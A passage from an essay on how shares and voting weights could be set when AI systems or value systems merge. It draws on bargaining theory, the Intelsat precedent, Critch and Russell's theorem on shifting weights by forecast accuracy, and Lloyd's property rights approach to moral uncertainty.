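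Some members wanted to weaken the link further. In the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969), from the talks on the permanent treaty, Kuwait argued that every nation had a right to a share. It proposed distributing 40 percent of the investment shares equally and 60 percent by use, because heavy users had more at stake. In an organisation of 80 members, a country that never used the satellites would have had 0.5 percent, and one that accounted for half of all use would have had 30.5 percent. The plan would also have cost poor countries money, because members had to supply capital in proportion to their investment shares.

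Use is only a rough measure of contribution in Shapley's sense. The United States supplied the technology and had the only rockets that could launch the satellites, and the formula included neither. But Intelsat could read its members' use from their bills, whereas calculating the Shapley value requires an estimate of what every possible coalition would have produced.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought presents Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence. Its main evidence is that Intelsat achieved global coverage within five years of its founding, and that weighted voting gave the leading country control while leaving its allies some influence. The comparison is limited because advanced AI has much more military value than communications satellites had, and governments have so far been less involved in developing it.

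A more detailed proposal, published by Forethought in January 2026, bases votes on ownership of the project. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would own 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train their own frontier models, with half divided equally and half by population. Investors could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only countries would have votes.

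A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, including those about the AI's alignment targets (the basic aims and principles its developers try to give it), would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Equity in the project would therefore give shareholders a say over the AI's values as well as its budget.

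### When wealth becomes moral weight

Setting shares by contribution gives more weight to the values of wealthier contributors. The 2026 proposal allocates 5 percent of the equity by population, so a country with a fifth of the world's people would get about 1 percent of the total equity from that portion. Forethought concedes that limiting the founders to a small group is unjust to most of humanity, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country.

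The Shapley value gives nothing to a party that adds nothing, so if the 60 million adherents of value system C are too poor to provide computing power, money or scarce skills, they get no share. Wealth also reflects inheritance and luck, which are poor guides to whose values deserve weight. A wealthy party could double its say in moral questions by doubling its investment, without gaining new adherents or offering a better argument.

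The best defence of setting shares by contribution is that it attracts resources. A party that wants more influence has to bring more to the joint project, and everyone can benefit from that. But investors can get a return without getting control. Forethought's plan does this for companies, which would earn profits on their equity but have no votes. Designers of a merged AI could repay contributors from its output and set the shares of its moral parliament on another basis. This would attract the same resources only if the contributors accepted a return without votes, and the strongest of them may not.

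### Dividing by fallback

What strong parties will accept depends on their fallbacks, meaning what each would get at the disagreement point. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide. If they fail to agree, A will have 30 and B will have 10. The Nash product with equal exponents gives each party its fallback and half of what remains:

A's part = (100 + A's fallback − B's fallback) / 2

A therefore gets 60 and B gets 40. The split depends only on the difference between their fallbacks, not on the number of people on each side or the merits of their values. A gains as much when B's fallback falls by one unit as when its own rises by one.

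Intelsat's formula based shares on use, but bargaining power also shaped the arrangement. By Forethought's account, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system in the early 1960s, then realised that they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc, and the United States insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight. Because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, the Europeans accepted American control for the time being in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent treaty replaced the guaranteed American majority with the 40 percent cap.

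The balance would be different today. The United States depends on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and on ASML, a Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. The 2026 proposal says that countries could try to win a place in an American project by threatening to withhold chips or equipment, supply China instead, ban their citizens from working on American AI, close their markets, or build a rival programme. Some could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. The proposal suggests that such threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up little by admitting its allies.

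### Rewarding threats

A party can raise its share by making disagreement worse for both sides, as long as the other side loses more. Suppose A commits to sabotage if the talks fail, which would take 5 units from A and 10 from B. A's fallback drops to 25 and B's to 0, so A's share rises to (100 + 25 − 0) / 2 = 62.5. B loses 2.5 units even though A never carries out the sabotage.

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends bargaining theory to cover threats like this. Each player first chooses what it will do if they reach no agreement, knowing that the choice will affect the bargain. At the resulting threat point, neither player can improve its bargain by changing its threat. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives the solution a firmer foundation and extends it to repeated dealings, where threats are much easier to enforce.

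Threats can leave a party worse off than if it had never bargained. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example with two players who would get 3 each if they pursued their own interests. Player 2 can instead take an action that lowers its own payoff to 2 and player 1's to −3. With that threat as the disagreement point, player 2 gets 4.75 in the Nash solution and player 1 gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining.

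Building threats also uses resources. In this version of the 100-unit example, each side can build a threat that would leave its maker 5 units worse off and the other side 10 units worse off. Building one uses 3 units of the joint stock. The table shows what A and B would get, in that order.

| | B builds no threat | B builds a threat |
|---|---|---|
| A builds no threat | 60, 40 | 56, 41 |
| A builds a threat | 61, 36 | 57, 37 |

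Each side does better by building a threat, whatever the other does. When both build one, the threats cancel out and each side ends up with 3 units less than if neither had built one. The same logic applies to anything that improves one side's fallback at the expense of the joint stock. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) includes lawsuits as well as arms in this kind of spending. A state that expected its AI to merge with a rival's would have a reason to give its AI weapons before the merger.

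### Would AIs merge without an arms race?

Participants in an online debate about mergers disagreed over whether AIs would fall into this trap. One proposed that if fighting an AI that wants only paperclips would destroy X units of resources, it is better to merge with it and spend half of X on paperclips. Another objected that this rule would encourage the paperclip AI to make war more destructive by investing in weapons and defences. The resulting arms race might lead to a war before anyone reached an agreement.

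The first participant replied that the AIs would not need to build anything. They could predict the outcome of an arms race and the resources it would use, and write the expected result into the terms of the merger. In the example with two threats, they would agree on 60 and 40 immediately and save 6 units.

This would prevent waste, but it would still reward the capacity to threaten. If A could build threats more easily than B, both would expect A to gain from an arms race, so A would get better terms without building any weapons. Parties that saw a merger coming would compete to acquire that capacity, perhaps years before the talks began. The reply therefore works best when the AIs meet before any of them has started to prepare.

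The AIs would also have to agree on who would win. An AI with a secret weapon might have to reveal it to prove its strength, and the other side could then find a defence. The optimist suggested that the other AI could first bind itself to concede more if an inspection confirmed the claim. For example, both sides could watch as it built a successor that contained the promise. Critics answered that even mentioning an advantage reveals something, and that the secret might be a way to cheat on such promises. One of them argued that the parties would need a neutral arbiter with control over all the relevant resources, which would amount to merging before they had agreed on terms. A weaker side might also bluff about its strength, or prolong the talks while it caught up.

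The optimist's case requires each side to verify the other's capabilities, including hidden ones. Human negotiators rarely manage this. AIs might do better if they could inspect each other's code, but it is easier to learn from code what a program will do than what weapons its owner has stored elsewhere.

### Rules that give threats less influence

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares bargaining rules by how much arming they encourage. In its model, agents can spend on "guns", which improve their threats but leave less to divide. Anbarci and colleagues find that when the two sides are alike, the equal sacrifice solution leaves both better off than the other rules studied, because it gives threats the least influence. They conclude that norms against threats can reduce the costs of conflict, even when those norms seem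 merely rhetorical.

The rules differ in what they make equal. Split-the-surplus gives both sides the same gain over their fallbacks. Equal sacrifice has both sides give up the same amount, measured from the best outcome each could get while the other still had its fallback. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and each one's utility is the square root of the number of units it gets, so each extra unit adds less utility than the last. If both fallbacks are zero, all four rules in the table give each party 50 units. Raising A's fallback to 25 units has very different effects under the four rules.

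| Bargaining rule | A's units when A's fallback is 25 and B's is 0 |
|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 59 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 68 |
| Nash product | 71 |
| Split-the-surplus | 83 |

If A could get that fallback by arming, it would gain 9 units under equal sacrifice and 33 under split-the-surplus, before subtracting the cost of the arms. But all four rules give 60 and 40 in the earlier example, where both parties valued every unit equally and had fallbacks of 30 and 10.

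Trade after a settlement can change whether a division rule leads to arming. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* studies two sides that settle a dispute over a resource and then trade. Arming before the settlement leaves less of the resource for production and trade. If the gains from trade are large, equal sacrifice or split-the-surplus can support peace without arming, whereas the Nash solution always leads to some arming. If the gains are small, every rule in the study leads to arming. Parties to a merger would presumably gain a lot from working together, which makes the choice of rule more important. But they would have to agree on the rule before they armed, and a party that was already strong would prefer one that rewarded strength.

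### Ignoring threats

Designers could also choose a disagreement point that ignores threats. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. One is the random dictator point, where a lottery picks one theory to decide everything and each theory's chance equals its credence. Another gives every theory its worst available outcome at once, even if no single option would do that. A third is doing nothing. The choice is open because bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if the talks failed.

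Suppose A and B each want as much as possible of the 100 units, and some other base gives A a share of 20 percent. If the disagreement point is the random dictator point, A expects 20 units and B expects 80, which leaves nothing to bargain over. If both fallbacks are instead zero, the worst outcome for each, maximizing the Nash product with exponents of 0.2 and 0.8 also gives A 20 units. Either disagreement point therefore gives A the share that the base assigned. But A would have no reason to accept 20 units if it could actually get 30 by staying out.

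Treutlein argues that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not measure gains from a threatened outcome. This requires a way to tell a threat from an ordinary fallback. He proposes a disagreement point that gives each party the best it could achieve if the others, alone or in groups, pursued their own interests efficiently in the way that was worst for that party. A's sabotage would not count, because it would leave A with 25 units instead of 30. A stronger army might count, since A could use it to take territory that it wanted anyway.

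Refusing to give in to a threat also works only if the other side expects the refusal. If A had foreseen that B would never give in, A would have had no reason to prepare the sabotage. If A has already bound itself to carry it out, B's refusal leaves both worse off. AIs that could show each other their code might be better than people at proving that they would not give in, but the same ability would help them prove that they would carry out a threat.

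### How fallbacks limit every other base

A party will not join if it expects less than its fallback, whatever basis the designers choose for setting shares. If A and B are dividing 100 units and have fallbacks of 30 and 10, A must get between 30 and 90 for both to join. Credence, population or contribution can determine only where in that range the division falls.

With three parties, the limits apply to pairs as well. In the example at the start of this section, A and B can make 70 without C, so C can get at most 30. For the same reason, B can get at most 50 and A at most 60. The next table divides the 100 units on different bases, using the credences and populations of value systems A, B and C from the earlier examples.

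| Base | A | B | C | Who would rather leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | A and B together |
| Credence | 50 | 30 | 20 | Nobody |
| Population | 10 | 30 | 60 | A alone, or with B |
| Square root of population | 19.3 | 33.4 | 47.3 | A alone, or with B |
| Shapley value | 45 | 35 | 20 | Nobody |

Setting shares by credence passes here only because the most credible value system happens to be the most productive. If the designers' credences in A and C were swapped, A would get 20 and leave.

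The parties could still use population by guaranteeing each party its solo output and dividing only the remaining 40 units by population. A would get 34, B 32 and C 34. Each party would do better than it could alone, but A and B would have 66 between them and could make 70 by leaving together. C would have to give up at least 4 units to keep them.

Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can give some players a reason to leave the group. In one example, three players would get 3 each without cooperation. Players 1 and 2 can help each other a good deal but get little from player 3, who benefits greatly from what they do. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67, but players 1 and 2 could guarantee themselves 5 each by cooperating without player 3.

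Sometimes no agreement can meet every party's expectations. In another of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 get 5 each when they pursue separate goals. Player 3 then gets 15, with 5 from its own actions and 10 as a side effect of theirs. If players 1 and 2 cooperate with each other, they can get 8 each, which leaves player 3 with 5. No agreement can give player 3 its 15 and the others 8 each. Treutlein's threat-free disagreement point avoids this conflict by setting player 3's fallback at 5. He proves that when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from every player, there is always a division that no group would leave, provided that the players outside the group would respond efficiently and without threats.

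These limits concern what a party expects to get, which can differ from its share of the votes. A party with 10 percent of the votes might join if the delegates usually found good compromises, or if the constitution protected what the party cared about most. A party with 40 percent might stay out if it expected to lose every important vote.

The limits also don't show whether a division is fair. A will refuse 20 whether its fallback of 30 comes from hard work or from theft. People with no fallback and nothing to contribute have no bargaining power, so they depend on the other parties' willingness to include them. Their prospects improve as the gains from merger grow. If the three value systems could produce 300 units together, with everything else unchanged, dividing the output by population would give A 30, B 90 and C 180. A would then do as well as it could alone, and no pair would gain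 by leaving. Forethought expects something similar with advanced AI, because agreement is easier when even a small fraction of the benefits is worth an enormous amount.

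## Revising shares by evidence and prediction

After a merger, the parties' fallbacks and contributions will change, and so will what everyone knows. A revision rule determines how shares respond. Critch and Russell derived one such rule for parties who disagree about facts as well as values. They proved that a Pareto-optimal AI must keep moving weight towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the AI has observed. The parties don't have to renegotiate, because they accept every later change before the AI starts.

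### Deriving the theorem

Suppose two parties choose a policy for their AI before it begins work, specifying what it will do after every possible sequence of observations. Each party has its own utility function and its own probabilities for what the AI will observe and what its actions will cause. Each knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. Let E1 and E2 be expected values under the beliefs of party 1 and party 2.

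The proof begins with a coin toss. The AI can toss a coin at the outset and follow one of two policies from then on, so if two policies give certain pairs of expected utilities, the AI can also achieve any average of those pairs. On a graph, the achievable pairs therefore form a shape with no dents. Every Pareto-optimal point lies on its outer edge, and for each point on that edge there are weights w1 and w2, adding up to 1, such that the policy maximises

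w1E1[U1] + w2E2[U2]

This looks like Harsanyi's weighted sum, but it measures each party's utility using that party's own beliefs.

Next, suppose a single agent thinks that a hidden coin flip has decided both how the world works and which goal is right. It assigns probability w1 to the world working as party 1 believes and U1 being the right goal, and probability w2 to the world working as party 2 believes and U2 being the right goal. This agent's expected payoff from any policy equals the sum above, so a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two parties only if it is optimal for this agent.

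The imaginary agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. Let P1 be the probability that party 1 gave to everything the AI has observed so far, given the AI's actions, and let P2 be the same for party 2. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability that the coin favoured party 1 is now

w1P1 / (w1P1 + w2P2)

At each decision, the agent therefore picks the action with the highest value of

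w1P1 × E1[U1] + w2P2 × E2[U2]

where the expectations take account of the observations so far. The real AI must choose the same way, so the parties' weights are now in the ratio w1P1 to w2P2. If the parties share the same beliefs, P1 always equals P2, the two factors cancel, and Harsanyi's fixed weights return. The same argument works for more than two parties.

### Betting on a cake

Critch and Russell illustrate the theorem with a robot that Alice and Bob own together. The robot is about to see a cake, which it can give to Alice, give to Bob or cut in half. Each owner gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it is red and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green.

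They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each value this bet at 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, compared with only 20 for an even split.

No fixed weights can produce this policy. The robot gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below 1/3, and gives Alice everything if her weight is above 2/3. Between those values, it cuts the cake in half. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options tie, but one of the owners still expects no more than 20.

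Shifting the weights does produce this result. Suppose the owners start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice had given red a probability of 0.9 and Bob had given it 0.1, so their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the cake to Alice now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

Both owners expect to gain weight from the arrangement. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that her weight will rise to 0.9 and a 10 percent chance that it will fall to 0.1, for an average of

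0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Bob expects the same average for his own weight. Their expectations add up to 1.64, although the two weights must always add up to 1. Someone who held an equal mixture of their beliefs would give red a probability of 0.5 and expect Alice's weight to average 0.5, its starting value. In general, a party expects its own weight to rise whenever its forecast differs from the weighted average of all the forecasts. Both sides will therefore sign the agreement beforehand, and at least one will end up with less weight than it expected.

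The robot bets only if Alice and Bob disagree strongly enough. If Alice were only 60 percent sure the cake was red and Bob only 60 percent sure it was green, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and the robot would cut the cake whatever its colour.

### How fast weights concentrate

A merged AI would make a great many observations and use all of them to revise its weights. If one party gives a probability of 0.6 to each of a series of events and the other gives 0.5, every event that happens multiplies the ratio of their weights by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If the weights start equal, the ratio after 20 such events in a row is 1.2^20, or about 38 to 1.

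| Events in a row | Ratio of weights | Weight of the party that said 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 6.2 to 1 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 38 to 1 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 1,470 to 1 | 0.0007 |

An unbroken run is an extreme case. If the events happen 60 percent of the time, as the better forecaster predicts, the ratio falls whenever one fails to happen, and reaching 38 to 1 typically takes about 180 events. An AI that recorded a thousand such events a day would reach that ratio in under five hours. The gap between the two forecasts is modest, and a party could easily forecast that much worse on matters unrelated to its values.

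In the theorem, weights are coefficients in a sum. Using them as votes would make revision much more abrupt. In a parliament that began with 50 delegates on each side, the first event alone would give the better forecaster 55 of the 100 seats and, under majority rule, complete control.

*Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, a post about coalitions of agents, notes that weights move exactly as money does among gamblers who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of a bankroll to stake. In the cake example, Alice would put a weight of 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green, and Bob would do the opposite. When the cake turns out to be red, they divide the whole pool in proportion to their stakes on red. Alice has 0.45 of the 0.50 on red, so she takes 0.9 of the pool.

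The post calls this a strange way for a self-interested party to bet. The Kelly criterion suits a gambler whose utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. A party in a coalition usually gains nothing from a little more weight until it reaches a tipping point where the joint decision changes. Left to itself, it would ignore bets that could not change a decision and avoid those that might push it past a bad tipping point. The post concludes that the bets make sense for the coalition as a whole but not necessarily for each member. They are therefore harder to defend to a member about to lose one.

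### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that works this way. It moves north, south, east or west on a grid that imitates a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that one move in five takes the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. The agent computed its policy in advance with a standard planning method, then acted in a world that matched one principal's beliefs.

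In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves. Principal 1 had been certain of this result, while principal 2 had given it a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of their weights had moved about sixfold in principal 1's favour. The agent then turned and went to goal 1. In the slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given a failed move a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

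A weight of zero can never recover, because multiplying it by any later probability gives zero. Principal 1 lost all its voting weight because of one overconfident belief about ice. A merged AI that used this rule would at least need to stop parties from assigning zero probability to anything.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would see its prospects at each stage, by running 100 simulations in the world as that principal believed it to be. Principal 2 would have thought its chances good until the ninth frame, when its expected reward dropped sharply. Principal 1 would have known after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1. Desai and colleagues note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Their principals had no way of doing so, and they report one run in each world, so the experiment only illustrates the temptation.

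### Will the losers honour the bet?

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob has good reason to ask for half. Critch and Russell suggest that making such bets explicit could help negotiations, provided the parties will still uphold the contract once the bets are settled. A robot that already controls the cake can enforce the result, but two states that share a military AI may be harder to hold to their agreement if they still have armies and access to its data centres.

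Founders could limit the losses by capping the weights. If no weight could rise above 0.7, a red cake would still go to Alice, since 0.7 × 30 = 21 is more than the 20 from cutting it. The bet would still be worth 27 to each owner, and Bob would keep 0.3 of the weight for the next decision. With a cap of 0.6, giving Alice the cake would score only 18, so the robot would always cut it and each owner would expect only 20. A cap can therefore protect the loser while preserving the gain that attracted both owners to the deal, but only if it is loose enough.

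Slowing every revision also has a drawback. A commenter on *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* raises the possibility that everyone stakes the same fraction of the Kelly amount. The reply is that the weights would then change less than they should after the first bet, and later decisions would go wrong. The policy would no longer be Pareto-optimal, although parties that fear losing everything might accept that in order to lose weight more slowly.

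Critch does not recommend the rule as it stands. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch described a conflict between cooperation and fairness. The case for Pareto-optimality is that nobody knows exactly how good each party's fallback is, so any unclaimed gain might have been enough to keep a party in the agreement. If Alice could get 22 elsewhere, she would reject an even split worth 20 but accept the bet. However, the same bet can also attract people because of their mistaken beliefs. Critch's hypothetical example is a podcast guest who agrees to use recording software that the host knows handles privacy poorly. Both like the plan, but the guest is worse off for having been wrong. When asked how the research might do harm, Critch imagined someone simply applying the formula, and people being badly hurt after they signed up because it looked excellent according to their own beliefs.

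### Good forecasts and good values

The rule also rewards accurate forecasting, which is the wrong quality to reward if the aim is to give good values more say. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips may forecast the weather better than a religious community does. Each accurate forecast would then shift the merged AI's priorities towards paperclips.

The imaginary agent in the proof makes sense of this only by treating how the world works and which goal is right as a single question. Its hidden coin determines both, so evidence that party 1 understands ice is also evidence that the AI should pursue party 1's goal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* calls the coin a fiction and acknowledges that many people would regard this mixing of "is" and "ought" as an error. It also speculates that if a person's mind approximates a bargain between several outlooks, a shift of weight between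 them might feel to that person like discovering the answer to a moral question.

Forecasts and values might be linked in particular cases. If a party's moral views depend on a claim about the world, such as what an animal can feel, there is some reason to reduce its influence when the claim turns out to be false. But the theorem treats all forecasts the same way, whether or not they relate to the party's values, so a forecast about the colour of a cake counts just as one about animals does.

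Filan pointed out that the stock market already rewards people for what they know, and seems to work. Critch answered that it also concentrates resources in the hands of the people and institutions that are best at predicting it. Filan replied that investors who know little about individual companies can buy an index fund. A party to a merger could do much the same by declaring the weighted average of everyone else's forecasts as its own. Its weight would then stay the same whatever happened. The AI would also use those forecasts to judge what served the party, which would be an advantage if they were better than the party's own. A cautious value system could protect its share this way, as long as it did not insist on its own view of the facts.

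One advantage of the rule over pooling moral credences is that it penalises exaggerated confidence. If Alice declares that she is 99 percent sure of red and the cake is green, her weight will fall to about 0.01 instead of 0.1. Parties can still be dishonest in other ways. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* warns that they may exaggerate their fallbacks to win a higher starting weight, or misstate their beliefs to make the AI's decisions appear to affect them more. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, takes a similar view of alignment with conflicting groups in general, treating it as a problem of designing rules for people who act strategically as well as one of optimisation.

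### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

The theorem assumes that an AI should adopt any change that both parties prefer. That is less compelling when they prefer it for contradictory reasons, which economists call spurious unanimity. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a group that must choose a voting rule for a proposed amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of the other members agree with them, so everyone votes to require a two-thirds majority, expecting to win.

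The cake bet has the same defect. Whatever the true probability of red, Alice's and Bob's expected payoffs from the bet add up to 30, while an even split gives them a total of 40. So at least one of them has an expected payoff of 15 or less and would do better with half the cake. Each owner can believe the bet is an improvement only by thinking the other is mistaken about the odds.

Agreement can be spurious even when people consider the same range of probabilities reasonable. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example of two politicians who share such a range but agree because their differences in taste and belief offset each other. The paper therefore requires the collective to respect unanimous preferences only among people with common tastes. Alice and Bob each want the cake for themselves, so such a rule would not oblige their robot to accept the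 bet.

Older results point to the same difficulty. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts theorems by Hylland and Zeckhauser and by Mongin showing that a group with differing beliefs cannot respect every unanimous preference and also maximise expected utility in the usual way, unless one member is a dictator. The paper finds that the problem persists even if the group may leave some options unranked. Critch and Russell's AI avoids dictatorship because it judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs instead of forming a single view of the facts.

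How much this objection matters depends on who is merging. Someone who designs an AI on behalf of the public should not exploit people's errors to win their consent. Two well-informed states that still disagree about the facts after years of argument are in a better position to gamble, and refusing to let them may leave them with no agreement.

### What the theorem leaves out

Critch would prefer the parties to share information before they settle the weights. An AI should leave people's preferences alone as far as possible, but their beliefs can improve through conversation. However, a party can gain by withholding information. Suppose Bob has secretly looked at the cake and knows that it is green. If he says nothing, he wins the bet and gets 30. If he tells Alice, they no longer disagree, the robot cuts the cake and he gets only 20, so he will want something in return for telling her.

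*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows, but leaves the procedure as an open problem. The theorem avoids the issue by assuming that each party already knows what the other believes and does not wish to change its mind. Filan asked whether such a disagreement could be rational, citing the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that people who start with the same beliefs and know each other's current opinions cannot keep disagreeing. Critch answered that neither condition is realistic, because people from different cultures start from different assumptions, and two people who argue for hours may still mean different things by the same word.

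The parties in the theorem also change their minds only when they observe something. Real people and computers can also do so just by thinking, and Critch calls the framework's failure to account for this a major shortcoming. If Alice later found a flaw in the reasoning behind her forecasts, the mistakes she had already made would still count against her.

Another open problem is that the parties would normally go on acting in the same world as their AI. Critch and Russell leave this to future work, but it could undermine the rule. If Alice can reach the cake before the robot does, she can dye it red. A state that gained weight by predicting cyberattacks would gain from launching them. The AI could avoid this by settling bets only on events that no party can influence, but such events might be rare once the parties are powerful.

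Some technical work lets several parties keep steering one system while it runs. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) treats a language model as an agent with several principals, each of which stands for one objective. As the model writes, each principal chooses an incentive to offer it, and the incentive cannot exceed the principal's reward for an output multiplied by a weight that the user has set:

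0 ≤ incentive ≤ weight × reward

The incentives settle into an equilibrium in which each principal's offer takes the others into account. The model keeps its original behaviour unless the result is attractive enough to it. Here a weight is the maximum influence a principal may use. The user sets the weights and no principal can tamper with what is being divided, but a merger of states would have neither safeguard.

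### Evidence about values

Forecasts are the wrong kind of evidence for deciding which values are correct. When shares rest on credence, the designers should revise them as their moral views improve. Lloyd considers how they should do this in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a working paper from a 2022 research fellowship. In the paper, an imaginary owner for each theory spends or trades a share set by credence. The Moral Marketplace Theory, which Lloyd later developed with Kaczmarek and Plant, has the same basic design.

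The working paper adds contracts that cover future decisions. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and will receive 100 units of money now and 100 later. The first 100 can go to projects D and E, and the next 100 to projects E and F. With d, e and f as the total spent on each project, the theories score the result as

10d + 2e + f for theory 1

d + 2e + 10f for theory 2

If each owner spends its half as it likes, theory 1's owner pays for D now and E later, while theory 2's owner pays for E now and F later. This outcome is worth 750 under either theory. If the owners instead agree to spend everything on D now and F later, the outcome is worth 1,100 under either theory. Each owner gives up control of the decision that matters less to it in return for control of the one that matters more.

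### What moral information is worth

Lloyd also asks how much the agent should pay for knowledge of which theory is true. In this case, the agent has equal credence in two theories and can first pay an infallible oracle to name the correct one. It then has 100 units to spend on X, Y and Z, which the theories score as

10x + 9y − 10z for theory 1

−10x + 9y + 10z for theory 2

Without the oracle, the owners agree to spend everything on Y, which is worth 900 to each. With the oracle, the agent becomes certain of the theory the oracle names, so the owner of that theory receives everything. If the oracle names theory 1, its owner spends all 100 units on X and scores 1,000 minus the oracle's fee. Each owner is certain that its own theory is true, so both expect to win and will agree to any fee below 100.

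An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness would pay up to the same limit for a different reason. It does not know which theory the oracle will name, but either way it will then act on the correct theory, so it expects to score 1,000 minus the fee. Lloyd counts this match in favour of the property rights approach, which can also explain why moral information has value.

For a merger between parties in conflict, the two lines of reasoning come apart. If the oracle names theory 1 and the AI buys only X, theory 2 scores the outcome at −1,000, a fall of 1,900 from what its owner had under the compromise. Somebody seeking the truth need not mind, because on that view a false theory has no claim to anything. But suppose a party cares about its own values whatever the oracle says, and gives itself a probability p of winning. Before any fee, it expects

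1,000p − 1,000(1 − p)

This exceeds 900 only if p is above 0.95, so a party with more than 5 percent doubt about the verdict would refuse the oracle even if the advice were free. As with the cake, the parties agree to consult the oracle only because each is sure of the verdict.

Real moral evidence would also be far weaker than an oracle's answers. It might consist of new arguments, thought experiments or discoveries about which creatures can suffer, and the parties could dispute how much each should change anyone's credence. A neutral judge of that evidence would have almost as much power over the shares as the oracle.

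### Rerunning old bargains

A change in credence raises a problem for contracts the owners have already made. In the example with projects D, E and F, theory 2's owner first lets everything go to D, in exchange for everything going to F later. Suppose the agent's credence in theory 2 falls from 50 to 20 percent in between. Lloyd thinks it would be wrong for the "dead hand" of past credences to control what the agent does now.

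Under Lloyd's rule, the agent imagines at each new decision that it has always had its present credences and its present evidence about the facts. It gives the owners shares on that basis in every decision it has ever faced, works out what contracts they would have made, and does what those contracts would require now. The imaginary owners believe that any contract about later decisions will be enforced. When many contracts would benefit everyone, Lloyd ranks them from each owner's point of view and chooses the one that leaves the worst-placed owner as high in its own ranking as possible.

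The fall in credence then reduces what theory 2's owner is due but does not cancel it. If the shares were 80 and 20 percent in both periods, Lloyd's method would still put all the early money into D, but it would put only about 66 units of the later money into F. The table compares this with two simpler rules.

| Treatment of the old contract | Later money for F |
|---|---|
| Honour it in full | 100 |
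| Rerun the bargain with the new credences | About 66 |
| Ignore it and apply the new shares | 20 |

Rerunning the bargain is a reasonable compromise for one person whose moral views have changed. It accounts for both what theory 2's owner gave up and the agent's new view that the theory deserved less from the start.

Lloyd's agent rewrites the bargain whenever evidence arrives, whereas Critch and Russell's AI keeps the original bargain permanently and uses evidence only to determine who has won under its terms. If Alice and Bob were two theories with equal credence and the robot followed Lloyd's rule, it would look at the red cake, ask what they would have agreed had they known the colour, and cut the cake in half. This would protect Bob from his mistake, but it would also rule out the bet that he and Alice both preferred.

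### Promises between parties

The loss is more serious when a contract works as insurance. In another of Lloyd's cases, the agent has 100 units to spend now and a 20 percent chance of getting 100 more. The owner of theory 2 wants to spend its half of any extra money on a project that is terrible by theory 1's standards. Theory 1's owner therefore spends its 50 units now on theory 2's priorities. In return, theory 2's owner promises that if the extra money arrives, it will spend about 25 of its 50 extra units on something other than that project.

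Suppose the terrible project does come up. If the owners had known from the start that it would, protection would have cost more, because the project would have been a certainty instead of a remote risk. Lloyd's rule therefore has theory 2's owner divert only about 5 units. This is much like an insurer cutting a payment after a fire because it would have charged more had it known the house would burn down.

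By theory 1's scores, signing the contract loses 50 points if the extra money never arrives. If the money arrives and the other owner keeps the promise in full, signing gains about 379 points compared with having no contract. If the agent reruns the bargain instead, the gain is about 36 points.

| Treatment of the promise | Expected gain to theory 1 from signing |
|---|---|
| Honour it in full | 0.2 × 379 − 0.8 × 50 = about 36 |
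| Rerun the bargain | 0.2 × 36 − 0.8 × 50 = about −33 |

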